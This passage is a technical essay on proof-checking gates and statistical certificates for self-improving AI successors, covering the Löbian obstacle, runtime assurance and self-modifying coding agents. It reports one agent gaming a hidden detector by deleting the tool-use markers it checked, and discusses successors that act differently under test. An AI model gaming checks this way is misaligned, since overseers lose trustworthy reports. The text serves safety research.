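
These results make it much more plausible that an AI successor could find difficult proofs and write them in a form that a program can check. They're weaker evidence that it could do so for each of its actions. A company that poses 4,000 problems can publish only the proofs that succeed, but a gate needs a proof about the particular action the successor wants to take now. Open problems in mathematics are also already stated precisely, whereas somebody has to write a specification and a model of the world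 before there is anything to prove about an action.

On the other hand, proving most actions acceptable should be far easier than solving an open problem. For many actions, the successor will be able to reuse an earlier proof with little more than the numbers changed. A closer example of what a gate would need is lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved theorems about. That project shows that agents can finish a large proof about one program, but not how reliably they could produce a new proof every few minutes.

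### When one proof for a program is cheaper

A designer can often choose between proving a whole program safe and proving each of its actions safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the program's proof takes 1,000 hours of work, and that a proof for a single action takes half an hour. After n actions, the separate proofs have cost n/2 hours. The two costs are equal when

n/2 = 1,000, so n = 2,000.

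If the program will perform more than 2,000 actions, the single proof is cheaper.

This assumes that the program stays the same. If its developers replace it after every 1,000 actions and have to start the proof again, they'll spend 1,000 hours each time to save 500, so the single proof will never save time overall. If they can repair the old proof in 100 hours, the single proof will still save time, but later. Two repairs bring its total to 1,200 hours, so the two methods take equal time after 2,400 actions.

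The program also can't do anything until its 1,000-hour proof is finished, and that proof may be impossible because some rare input makes the program unsafe. With separate proofs, the successor can start after half an hour, but each new action has to wait for its own proof. That delay is too long for actions like braking a car, though it is fine for ordering a machine part.

### Checking a proof by looking at a few places

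If the proposer can write a long proof, the gate may not have to read all of it. But reading only a few random lines of an ordinary proof wouldn't be safe. If a million-line proof contains one wrong step, a check of 100 random lines will miss it 99.99 percent of the time.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues proved in 1992, shows that random checking can work if the prover rewrites the proof in a code in which any supposed proof of a false statement has errors in many places. Pudlak explains that the checker then needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the proof, however long it is, to be confident that it's correct. If a false proof passes one round of checks with probability at most 1/2, it passes 40 independent rounds with probability less than one in a trillion.

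The prover must fix the coded proof before the checker reveals which bits it will read. Otherwise the prover could invent suitable bits for just those places. The checker could store a copy of the whole proof, but cryptographic versions avoid this by using a hash function, which turns a long text into a short fingerprint. The prover sends the fingerprint first and later reveals only the bits the checker asks for, along with a little evidence that they match the fingerprint.

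This adds the assumption that the prover can't find two different texts with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist because there are more possible texts than fingerprints. Nobody has proved that finding one is impossible in practice. Cryptographers trust good hash functions because years of attempts to break them have failed, but this record is less reassuring if the prover is a successor AI that may be better at breaking them than any person.

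Some versions compute the random places from the fingerprint, so that the prover can send everything in one message. The prover can then try many false proofs in private until one gets a set of places where it passes. One chance in a trillion is no longer small enough, so the designers have to make success unlikely even after as many attempts as the prover has the computing power to make.

Only the checker saves work. The prover still has to find the whole proof, write it out, and do the extra work of turning it into the special code. Pudlak stresses that results of this kind concern how one can check proofs and give no new information about their lengths. A proof with 10^95 symbols remains out of reach because nobody can write it down to encode it.

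M also faces a logical difficulty. A checker that reads only a few bits never has the whole proof of φ. At best it learns □φ, that some proof of φ exists, and even that comes with a small chance of error. People who believe that everything T proves is true can then conclude φ, so the only new risks for them are that the checker misses an error by chance or that the hash function is broken. But M is in much the same position as when its assistant sent only a message that A was provable, although it now has much better evidence that the message is true.

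M could try limiting the length of the hidden proof. For any fixed length N, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most N symbols, then φ". But when φ is a contradiction, this statement is Con(N), and by Pudlak's lower bound its proof must be nearly as long as N.

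## Safe actions that the checker refuses

A gate that demands proof will also turn away some actions that would have done no harm. This can happen in three ways:

- The action is safe, but T can't prove it.
- T can prove it, but the proposer doesn't find the proof while the action is still worth taking.
- People have good evidence that the action is safe, such as a long record of successful tests, but its safety doesn't follow from the axioms and the model of the world that the gate uses.

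A stronger theory T would let the checker accept some of the safe actions that are now unprovable, but the designers would have to trust the extra axioms. Better search would let it accept actions whose proofs are currently found too late. Neither change helps a proposer that has only test results, because there is no proof for it to find.

### A loop that always ends

The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff uses Goodstein's theorem as an example of a statement that Peano arithmetic can prove case by case but not in general. The theorem is about sequences that anyone can compute. To get the second term, we write the first as a sum of powers of 2, write the exponents in the same way, replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1. To get the third, we write the second in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1, and so on.

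Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The next step turns this 3 into a 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 3 again. Written in powers of 4, the number 3 contains no 4 to replace, so the sequence falls to 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the first step gives 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also reaches 0, but only after more than 10^100,000,000 steps.

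We can prove that every sequence ends by replacing the base with the infinite ordinal ω at each stage. The number 4 becomes ω^ω, and 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. A descending sequence of ordinals must be finite, so the numbers must reach 0.

Larger starting numbers need taller towers of ω. The number 16, which is 2^(2^2), needs ω^(ω^ω), and 65,536 needs one more level. Peano arithmetic can carry out the argument for any fixed height, with a longer proof for each extra level, but not for all heights at once.

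Suppose a gate uses Peano arithmetic and requires a proof that every installed program stops. A proposer submits a routine that takes any number n and follows its Goodstein sequence down to 0. The routine always stops, but the gate refuses it because no proof in Peano arithmetic covers every n. If the proposer submits each run as a separate action, the gate can accept "run it on 3" and "run it on 4", each with its own proof. These proofs don't grow very fast, since every starting number below 65,536 needs a tower of exponents with at most four levels.

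The gate would then approve the run on 4, which no computer could finish. A more useful specification would set a limit, such as a million steps. A finite computation settles whether a given run stops within that limit, so Peano arithmetic proves the answer either way. The proposer could also add a counter to the routine to end any run after a million steps. The new routine provably stops for every n, and it cuts short only runs that would have broken the limit.

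Unprovable truths of this kind arise only when the specification covers unlimited time or unlimited inputs. Most limits on payments, memory or speed can be written to cover only bounded time and bounded inputs. The problem is harder to avoid for changes whose safety depends on T being sound, such as a new rule that lets a machine act on □φ without having a proof of φ.

### Demanding proof of benefit

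Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, is a program that may rewrite any part of itself. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it, the machine makes a change once its proof searcher has proved that the change raises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes it can expect. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the proof has to compare the change with carrying on as before, including further search for something better. A change that is merely harmless therefore doesn't qualify.

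This is much more than the gate required for a payment or a packet filter. The machine needs a theory of how well its future versions will do in the world. A system can prove statements about probabilities from a probabilistic model, but as Wu and colleagues point out, the practical difficulty is obtaining a suitable model, and then a proof, for a complex learning system.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a change whose benefit is hard to prove. A tool for running tests may help a program that uses a language model to write code, but a tool designed for one setting may confuse the program in another, and the effect depends on how the language model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to prove what the effect will be, although an experiment could give a good indication. Zhang and colleagues concluded that proving most changes beneficial is impossible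 in practice, and built a self-modifying system that relies on experiments instead.

The system started with one coding agent, which consisted of a fixed language model, instructions, and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeated the following steps 80 times.

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test results, propose a new feature, and add it to a copy of its own code.
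3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The first agent solved 20.0 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and the best agent solved 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model never changed, so the gains came from better tools and working methods. Some of the gains carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the SWE-bench agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 percent and the best scored 59.5 percent.

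A new agent didn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in performance, so a gate that accepted only improvements would have refused two of its ancestors. A system that always built on its latest version, with no archive, did worse. This is evidence against requiring every step to be beneficial. It is weaker evidence against a gate whose specification concerns only safety, because an agent can become temporarily worse at programming without becoming dangerous.

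A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that a high test score doesn't always mean the problem was solved. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it hadn't, and the agents in their system looked for a way to prevent this. Special markers recorded each real use of a tool, and a detector hidden from the agents checked for those markers in the model's own text. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the detector had nothing to find. Another scored 1.67 by actually reducing the false claims.

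Requiring a proof wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agent from cheating. If the specification had been "the detector finds no markers", the agent could have supplied a valid proof. The gate would have had to require a proof that every use of a tool leaves a marker in the log. The designers could have written that invariant down, and a proof of it would have covered every future run, not just the three tasks tested.

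Related systems keep less of the original design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents using a measure based on how well their whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. Zhang and colleagues kept their system's rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let the system edit its own procedure for making modifications.

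None of these systems has a guarantee that covers every later version. We would know that each change a Gödel machine accepted was worth making if its axioms were true, whereas for the archive we know only how each agent scored on at most 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behavior and ran everything in isolated environments, but they warned that repeated modification could amplify a fault over many generations if a benchmark leaves out safety.

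For AI systems that act in the open world, a lack of suitable premises is probably the most important reason the checker refuses safe actions. Simple limits avoid many unprovable truths, and late proofs should become less common as AI gets better at proving things. But faster search can't prove what a new tool does to a language model, or how customers will react to a message, if the axioms don't settle it. In narrower work, such as code for an operating system, most of the premises already exist, and late proofs are likely to block more actions.

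### Statistical certificates

Instead of a proof, a gate can ask for strong statistical evidence. Wu and colleagues compare a proposed version with the current one on randomly chosen tasks and install it only if the results pass a test. They also fix an error budget δ for the system's whole life. The kth proposal that reaches the test gets the share

α = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first shares are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the shares never add up to more than 0.05. A change that is no improvement has at most an α chance of passing its test. The probability of ever accepting such a change is therefore at most the sum of the shares, or 5 percent, however many proposals the system makes.

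The test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The stake starts at 1, grows by half whenever only the new version solves a task, and halves whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the results any number of times and accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α. This threshold is 40 on the first proposal, which takes ten wins in a row to reach, and 2,200 on the tenth, which takes nineteen.

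The guarantee covers the average score on a stated kind of task and, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't limit rare disasters. Suppose a change raises the average score but deletes a user's files once in 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs would miss the deletion about 90 percent of the time, and a deletion that did occur might count as one failed task. A proof that the program never deletes those files covers all the runs. The statistical guarantee also assumes that the new version behaves the same way during the test and afterward, which is a poor assumption about a successor that can recognize a test.

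Wu and colleagues keep parts of the proof-checking design. They store the test data, the scoring program and the record of the error budget where a proposed change can't alter them. A change to any of these needs a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old rules doesn't cover it.

They measured the drawbacks on a program that numerically integrates 36 functions, where they knew the true success rate of every setting. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposals.

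| Rule for accepting changes | Runs that accepted a change with no benefit | Final success rate | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under a shared budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Refusing everything lost about 30 percentage points. The shared budget gave a slightly better result than screening alone but needed almost nine times as many comparisons. In a version of the task with a stricter accuracy requirement, screening alone made no errors and matched the shared budget's success rate.

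In simulations with noisier results, testing each change separately led to a false acceptance in between 3 and 4 percent of runs, and the shared budget lowered this to about 0.2 percent. But the shared budget also led to worse final results in all four settings. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little damage. At the 5 percent level, one test had a 29 percent chance of accepting an improvement of 0.10 on the simulation's scale. At the tenth proposal's share of the budget, the chance was under 5 percent. No other test with the same data and error limit could have exceeded 15 percent.

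A fixed lifetime error budget also limits how long a system can keep improving. Suppose no set of test results can ever be more than 1,000 times as likely for a real improvement as for a useless change. If a test accepts a useless change with probability at most α, it accepts a real improvement with probability at most 1,000α. If the values of α for all the tests add up to 0.05, the expected number of accepted changes is at most 50, even if the system runs forever. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Collecting more data for each test can avoid the limit. Proofs aren't subject to it, because accepting a valid proof doesn't use up any of the error budget.

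Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first proposed change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the confirmation data, and the gate accepted it. The second had looked slightly better during development, but it won 401 of the decisive comparisons and lost 405, so the gate refused it. On images set aside for a final audit, the refused version was better by only 0.04 points. When they revised the paper, Wu and colleagues stopped counting some earlier results as certified improvements because the recorded bounds didn't support accepting them.

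A less strict gate can limit the share of bad changes instead of trying to prevent every one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a method called TRUST. In their main experiments, TRUST guaranteed that on average no more than 30 percent of accepted changes would lower the score by 10 percentage points or more. They tested it over 30 rounds on three sets of question-answering and programming tasks, with two language models. The table shows averages over the six combinations of task set and model.

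| Gate | Final gain (percentage points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 51% |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Shared budget, Bernstein test | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Shared budget, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14% |

The two strictest gates made no errors because they accepted only three changes between them across all their runs. The basic Hoeffding test that Wu and colleagues describe can be this strict. It requires the measured gain on n tasks to exceed √(2 ln(1/α)/n). With 200 tasks and a 5 percent budget spread evenly over 30 rounds, α is 1/600 and the required gain is about 25 percentage points, which few single changes achieve.

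TRUST refused about 86 percent of the real improvements and still finished slightly ahead of the gate that accepted any change with a higher score. That gate gained quickly at first and then lost ground by accepting harmful changes, although it finished ahead in two of the six combinations. Refusing a good change does more harm when opportunities to improve are rare, and these experiments offered a new candidate every round.

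A limit on the share of bad changes suits question-answering programs, where a later change can make up for the score lost to a bad one, but it is far too weak where one bad change could be disastrous. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same test examples, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to determine the right size of that correction from the data.

Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system that changes a language model's instructions and tools but leaves the model fixed. One part of the system, a statistical gate, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It then subtracts an allowance for how the change may alter the tasks the system meets. If the result is too low, the gate reports "no solution found" and keeps the old version. Sengupta acknowledges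 that the gate could keep refusing new versions indefinitely. To reduce the loss, the system can keep a good solution to a task even when it refuses the version that produced it.

Each statistical method in the system has a published guarantee, but Sengupta says nobody has proved that the combination is safe when the system produces the data used to judge it. The experiments don't show that it is safe either. On 52 software tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another, but these were single runs that left out the gate for self-modifications because it took too long.

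### When stopping is dangerous

Refusing a change isn't always safe, although in the examples so far it has left a working system as it was. If the current version has a security hole, refusing the repair leaves the hole open. If a car is overtaking a truck and the next steering command arrives without a proof, stopping would leave the car in the path of oncoming traffic.

Control engineers deal with this through runtime assurance. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simpler, verified one is the backup. A switch lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still take over safely. The complex controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody can verify, as long as the switch works and the backup's guarantee covers the situation.

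The vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the switch decides every half second and the vehicle keeps its speed until the next decision, it covers 10 metres and then needs 25 more to stop, or 35 in total. If it accelerates to 21 metres per second in that half second, it needs about 37.8 metres in total.

With an obstacle 36 metres ahead, the switch refuses to let the vehicle accelerate but lets it keep its speed. Half a second later, the obstacle is 26 metres away. Keeping the same speed would again need 35 metres, so the switch refuses, and the backup brakes and stops the vehicle with a metre to spare. This refusal is safe because the previous approval ensured that braking would still work. The invariant is that the backup can always stop the vehicle safely from its present state.

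Waiting for a proof uses up some of this room. If each decision took two seconds, the vehicle would need 65 metres to keep its speed, because it would travel 40 metres before the backup could start to brake. Slow proofs therefore lower performance even when every proof succeeds.

The backup also has to fit the maneuver. Once the car is far enough past the truck, finishing the pass is safer than dropping back, so a backup that can only brake is no use. The switch should let the car begin to pass only if, at every point, the backup could either return the car to its lane or finish the pass. If no such backup exists, the car stays behind the truck. The switch may still be refusing a safe action, but refusing before the pass begins does no harm.

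Shielding applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. A shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later, including those the program would otherwise try in order to learn. To find these actions, the designers start with a model of all the situations the system could be in and remove those that break the safety rule. They then remove every situation in which all the available actions could lead to a removed one, and repeat until there are none left to remove. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining situations.

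Suppose a robot must never run out of power, uses one unit of charge per step, and stands d steps from its charger with c units left. It can get back as long as c is at least d. With 6 units at a distance of 3, it may take a step away from the charger, which leaves 5 units at a distance of 4. Another step away would leave 4 units at a distance of 5, so the shield blocks it. The robot can explore freely within these limits, and the shield needs no information about what the robot is trying to learn.

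Both methods still depend on the model being accurate. If the robot sometimes uses two units on a carpet, the condition c ≥ d is too weak. Calculating a shield also becomes harder as the model grows, because each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of situations, so thirty features can produce about a billion.

### Choosing designs that are easy to prove

A defender of the gate can reply that when a design is hard to prove safe, the proposer can choose another that does the same job and is easier to prove safe. The step counter on the Goodstein routine and the check of s + x ≤ 100 before each payment are examples. The Simplex architecture applies the idea on a larger scale, using a simple switch and a simple backup so that nothing has to be proved about the complex controller. A successor that writes its own code can plan for the proof from the beginning, which engineers verifying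 existing software cannot do.

This reply is strong where a program can detect danger in time and has a safe alternative. Payments meet both conditions, as does a vehicle with good brakes and a clear view. The added tests reduce performance somewhat, but often by much less than refusing the whole program would. Necula and Lee's packet filters without run-time checks were only about 25 percent faster than the same filters with checks inserted.

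It is much weaker when the claim to be proved is that a change is useful. The easiest packet filter to certify is one that rejects every packet. A proposer that looks only for short proofs will tend toward designs like that, so something else has to reward usefulness. Tests can do this while proofs enforce the safety limits. Zhang and colleagues' system chose its coding agents by their scores. It could also have required a proof that each agent stayed inside its isolated environment and logged every use of a tool. A misleading score would then lead the system to choose a worse programmer, but not an agent that broke those limits. The designers would still have to find a version of the environment and the logging for which such proofs are feasible.

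Some tasks have no easily proved limit that would guarantee safety. A program that gives medical advice may need to recommend a drug known from trials to have a small chance of causing serious harm. The proposer can make it easy to prove that the dose stays below a stated maximum, but trial results cannot prove that a particular patient will be safe, however the program is designed. Withholding the drug is also unsafe if the patient needs it.

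## Approving a proof-checked successor in advance

In the examples so far, the gate has stayed with whoever set the rules. A kernel checks a packet filter before running it, and a vehicle's switch sits between the controller and the brakes. A parent might instead build a successor that carries its own gate and works alone. Suppose the successor runs a space probe, and signals between it and the parent take 20 minutes each way. If the parent has to check every proof, the probe waits at least 40 minutes before each action. With its own checker, the probe could act as soon as it had found and checked a proof.

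The parent would then have to approve the successor's actions before knowing what the particular actions and proofs will be. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found the Löbian obstacle in this situation, and giving the successor a proof checker doesn't remove it.

### The step that is still missing

Let B be the action of building the successor A0 and switching it on. The parent A1 acts only on proofs in T, so it needs a proof in T that B achieves the goal G. The argument would go like this:

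1. A0 takes an action b only after its checker has accepted some text as a proof of b → G. A1 can prove this from A0's code.
2. The checker accepts only valid proofs in T. A1 can prove this too, because it is a statement about how a small program compares lines of text with fixed rules.
3. So if A0 takes an action b, then b → G has a proof in T.
4. If b → G has a proof in T, then b → G is true.
5. So any action that A0 takes achieves G.

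A1 also has to know that A0 will act, or that no harm follows if it doesn't. Weaver suggests two ways to arrange this. A0 could have a slow method that is certain to reach the goal, and search only for a faster one. Or the designers could define the goal so that searching completely and finding nothing counts as acceptable.

The remaining step, step 4, is the soundness schema for the sentences b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 4 only for actions where T already proves b → G.

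The checker helps with the first two steps by preventing A0 from acting on a faulty proof if its search program has a bug. A1 therefore knows that a complete, valid proof will be in A0's memory before A0 moves. But A1 doesn't know which text that will be, so it can't use the conditionals that T proves for particular texts. It would need a single statement that combines all of them, which is equivalent to step 4.

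The budget of 100 shows how strange the result is. Compare two successors that may make a payment x when s has already gone out:

- The first adds s and x and pays if the sum is at most 100.
- The second pays if its checker accepts a proof in T of the sentence s + x ≤ 100.

The two successors make the same payments if T is consistent and the second always finds a proof when there is one. A1 can easily approve the first, since T proves that the addition routine works, but it can't approve the second. To do so, it would have to rule out a proof of 101 ≤ 100 for the case where s is 100 and x is 1. T refutes 101 ≤ 100, so it would have such a proof only if it were inconsistent. A1 would have to prove in T that T is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's second theorem if T is consistent. Neither Weaver nor Fallenstein and Soares make this comparison, but it follows from the theorem.

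So if a program can test a condition directly, designers who want advance approval should install that test instead of a proof checker. The difficulty remains for conditions that no quick test can settle, such as whether a new program will stay within its budget on every input.

### Checking on arrival and checking after the parent has left

If A1 keeps the checker, it receives a specific proof and follows it line by line to the conclusion b → G. It never uses step 4, so proof-by-proof checking fully answers the objection.

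A1 still has to approve building A0, but it needs a different proof, one showing that A0 can affect the world only by sending texts to the gate and that running A0 won't use up electricity or computing time that A1 needs for something else. This may be very hard to prove for a real computer, but it is a claim about wiring and software and doesn't depend on whether A0's theorems are true.

If A0 has its own motors and its own gate, A1 will not be there to read the proofs. Checking each proof is then only part of an answer, because A1 also has to say beforehand that whatever the gate accepts will turn out well, which requires step 4.

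The same distinction applies to self-modification. If a system replaces its search program but keeps the old gate in front of its motors, the gate still checks each action the new program proposes, so the program does not need advance approval. A separate machine that the system builds from outside parts does need it, even if the machine has a perfect copy of the gate.

| Arrangement | What A1 must prove before building | Does A1 need step 4? |
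|---|---|---|
| A0 sends proofs to A1's gate | A0 can't affect the world in any other way | No |
| A1 replaces its own search program and keeps its gate | The new program can't change or bypass the gate | No |
| A0 chooses from a list of actions that A1 has already proved good | A0 never leaves the list | No |
| A0 works elsewhere with its own copy of the gate | Whatever the gate accepts achieves G | Yes |

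This classification is an inference from the logic. Weaver separates successors that act from those that only prove theorems, but doesn't classify them by whose gate they use.

The list of actions works because Löb's theorem allows step 4 wherever T already proves the conclusion. Before the probe leaves, A1 could prove 1,000 maneuvers acceptable and let A0 choose among them. That may be enough for a probe with a routine job, but it doesn't help if A0 is supposed to find actions A1 hasn't thought of.

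A person who installs the gate and leaves is in a better position than A1, because people can accept step 4 from outside T. Leaving is still riskier than staying. A false axiom can cause harm either way, but someone who sees each proposal can notice an absurd conclusion and stop the action.

Designers can give A1 the same advantage by adding the soundness schema for T to its axioms. A1 can then approve any number of T-gated successors side by side. But as in the chain of weaker successors, none of these can approve a T-gated successor of its own.

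### The suggester and the verifier

In Fallenstein and Soares's model of decision-making, building a successor is an ordinary action. The agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a, each from a finite list. The action includes both what the agent does in the outside world and the state in which it leaves its own program. A function EU(o, a) gives the action's expected utility as a value between 0 and 1. T must contain a definition of this function, but the agent never has to calculate it.

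They call the untrusted component that proposes an action the suggester, and the component that checks its proof the verifier. A fallback policy names a default action for every observation, and the agent takes this default unless the suggester supplies a valid proof in T of the target theorem:

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action).

Suppose the suggested action is a self-modification that turns the agent into a new suggester and verifier with a new fallback policy. The agent might also stop working as designed, for example because something outside interferes with its program. The expected utility of the modification is an average over the case where this happens and everything the new agent might observe.

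Some invented numbers show what T can and can't prove. The old default action is worth 0.40.

| What happens after the modification | Probability | Utility if the new agent takes its default | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The path is clear | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The path is blocked | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| The agent breaks down | 0.1 | 0.2 (no default applies) | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.44 |

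T can prove that the modification would be worth 0.44, better than 0.40, if the new agent always took its default action. But the new agent will sometimes follow its suggester instead, so T also has to prove that the new agent never does worse than its own default. T can show from the code that the new agent departs from its default only when it has a proof that the departure is at least as good. Concluding from the existence of that proof that the departure is at least as good again requires soundness.

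Fallenstein and Soares show that if T could take that step in general for its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it would already have to prove that every action is at least as good as the new default, for every observation. In other words, T would prove that the new fallback policy is the worst possible policy, which is false if some action is worth only 0.1 when the path is clear.

Their procrastination paradox fits the same model, with pressing the button as the default. If T contained the soundness schema for itself, then at every moment the verifier would accept a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Even a perfect checker would not help, because every proof is valid in T and the fault is in T's axioms.

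### When the fallback is to carry on as before

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has nearly the same design but a different default. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, its default is to remain a Gödel machine, which means facing the same kind of choice a moment later. This creates a second difficulty. To prove that an action is strictly better than the default, T has to put an upper limit on how well the default would turn out. If T were inconsistent, a machine that took the default could then accept a proof for any action, and its suggester might happen to propose the best one. T can't rule out its own inconsistency, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than the default.

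A fallback such as switching off avoids this, because its value doesn't depend on what T proves. The first difficulty remains, because an action's expected utility includes everything that happens afterward. Even if the agent moves its arm without changing its program, the result depends partly on proofs it will accept later. If the agent had to show that the movement was worthwhile in this sense, it could need step 4 even for an ordinary action.

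The budget gate doesn't have this problem. The sentence 40 + 35 ≤ 100 is about one payment, and it stays true whatever the gate accepts next. Fallenstein and Soares don't discuss rules of this kind, but their model suggests why such rules work. When a specification covers one step at a time, the sentence the gate checks doesn't depend on later proofs. The claim that the total will never exceed 100 does depend on them, so people have to reach that conclusion outside T.

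Checking proofs on arrival therefore succeeds only in a limited sense. A1 can accept each good action when its proof arrives, but it can't prove in advance that an agent that keeps doing this will do well. This applies to A1's own future decisions as much as to A0's. If a person checks the proofs instead, nobody demands such an advance proof, because the person has already decided to use this procedure.

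### A successor that only proves theorems

Weaver distinguishes permission to act from permission to delegate. When an assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine M has to decide only whether the report entitles M to perform one action. But if M lets a second agent act in its place, M has to affirm every such judgment the agent might ever make. According to Weaver, one solution is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act, and to have M decide what to do with the results.

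For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. It might be free to replace its search methods, its stored lemmas and how it chooses what to prove next, but the part that decides when an action is permissible would have to stay the same.

The machine can still improve a lot within these limits. If a rewrite lets it find proofs a thousand times faster, it can act in many situations where it previously had to use the fallback. Nobody has to understand the new search program, as long as it can't reach the protected code. But the machine can't improve the protected part or send out a copy of itself to work alone. Every action by every assistant has to pass through one place, so the probe would have to wait 40 minutes for each action.

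Weaver's method lets M act on the assistant's result A without seeing a proof, provided M knows that A is provable in the right system. It introduces a notion weaker than truth, "assertible", and a rule that "A is assertible" permits whatever A permits. The gate requires the proof itself, so it works even when M knows nothing about the assistant's reasoning.

Using the gate means giving up what Weaver calls naturalistic trust. M should be able to treat another reasoner in its environment as a source of knowledge, much as a person uses a calculator without redoing the sum. But even if M knows for certain that its assistant reasons correctly in T, M must still check each proof.

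Refusing to accept reports without proofs is mostly an advantage when the successor is untrusted. A gate that accepted such reports from reliable sources would need a way to decide which sources were reliable, and a successor could try to appear reliable. Naturalistic trust would be more valuable between two copies of the same program on secure hardware, where checking everything twice is mostly wasted effort.

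### Version number 1,000,000

Someone who verifies software may find all this irrelevant. Engineers regularly prove things about programs, although no general method can decide every question about every program. A machine that designs its own successor doesn't have to deal with every program, because it can pick one that is easy to verify.

One standard technique divides all the situations a program might face into a few groups. For a warehouse robot, these could be "far from people", "close and slow", "close and fast" and "collision". An arrow connects one group to another if any situation in the first could lead, under the new control program, to any situation in the second. If the only arrows from "far from people" and "close and slow" lead to those same two groups, a robot that starts in either one will never collide with anyone, however long it runs. The diagram may include arrows for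 changes that never happen in practice. These make the analysis more cautious, but its conclusion that the robot is safe still holds.

This approves all of the robot's future behavior in advance. As with the verified compiler, the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply, because the control program doesn't use proofs to make decisions. Most of the systems engineers verify today are successors of this kind.

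For more complicated changes, the verifier proposes requiring a proof of safety with each modification. Some safe modifications will have no proof, but the machine can look for others that do. This is the same gate as before, and a defender of research on the Löbian obstacle can accept all of it and still object that a simpler design doesn't help if it also acts on proofs in T, because the obstacle isn't the difficulty of verifying particular safe programs.

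The defender's stronger point is that people who recommend the proposal rely on an argument that the first version isn't allowed to use when it judges the second. They reason that the first version accepts only modifications with a proof of safety, so the second version will be safe, and so on. This reasoning uses step 4.

The difficulty is greatest for a long line of successors. Version 999,999 may design version 1,000,000 on principles that neither the first version nor its human designers could follow. Nobody can examine that design at the start, so the only argument for the last version's safety is that every version builds only safe successors. A proof about a specific program, such as one that a loop stops after ten rounds, doesn't help here because the program hasn't been written yet.

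Whether the verifier or the defender is right depends on what each proof of safety has to establish. The verifier is right if each proof only has to cover a property of the next version, such as keeping to the budget and keeping the gate in place. Version 1 proves this about version 2, version 2 proves it about version 3, and nobody has to think about version 1,000,000 until version 999,999 has designed it. But if "safe" means that everything that follows from the modification will be acceptable, the defender is right, because the proof about version 2 then has to cover whatever version 2 builds, and whatever that builds in turn, which means relying on proofs that don't exist yet.

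The stepwise reading seems to me the better basis for a design when designers can find a suitable property, as they often can for budgets, memory and access to files. It is much less clear what property of a single version would guarantee that its distant descendants don't cause a catastrophe, and the defender chose the example with that sort of danger in mind.

Another objection is that people plan for their future selves without proving anything, so an AI should be able to do the same. The usual reply is that even a small error rate adds up over many changes. A person who existed as a computer program might make a billion small changes to it, using careful judgment each time. If one change in a million went wrong, there would be about a thousand mistakes. To have a 99 percent chance of making none, the person would need an error rate of about one in a hundred billion per change. Ordinary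 judgment is far less reliable than that, and formal proof may be the only known method that could be reliable enough.

This reply assumes that a single mistake is fatal. If later versions can notice and reverse a bad change, a much higher error rate may be acceptable. The exception is mistakes that damage the ability to notice mistakes, which are a good reason to protect the gate with proofs even where judgment or testing is enough for everything else.

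### Does the parent already believe that T is sound?

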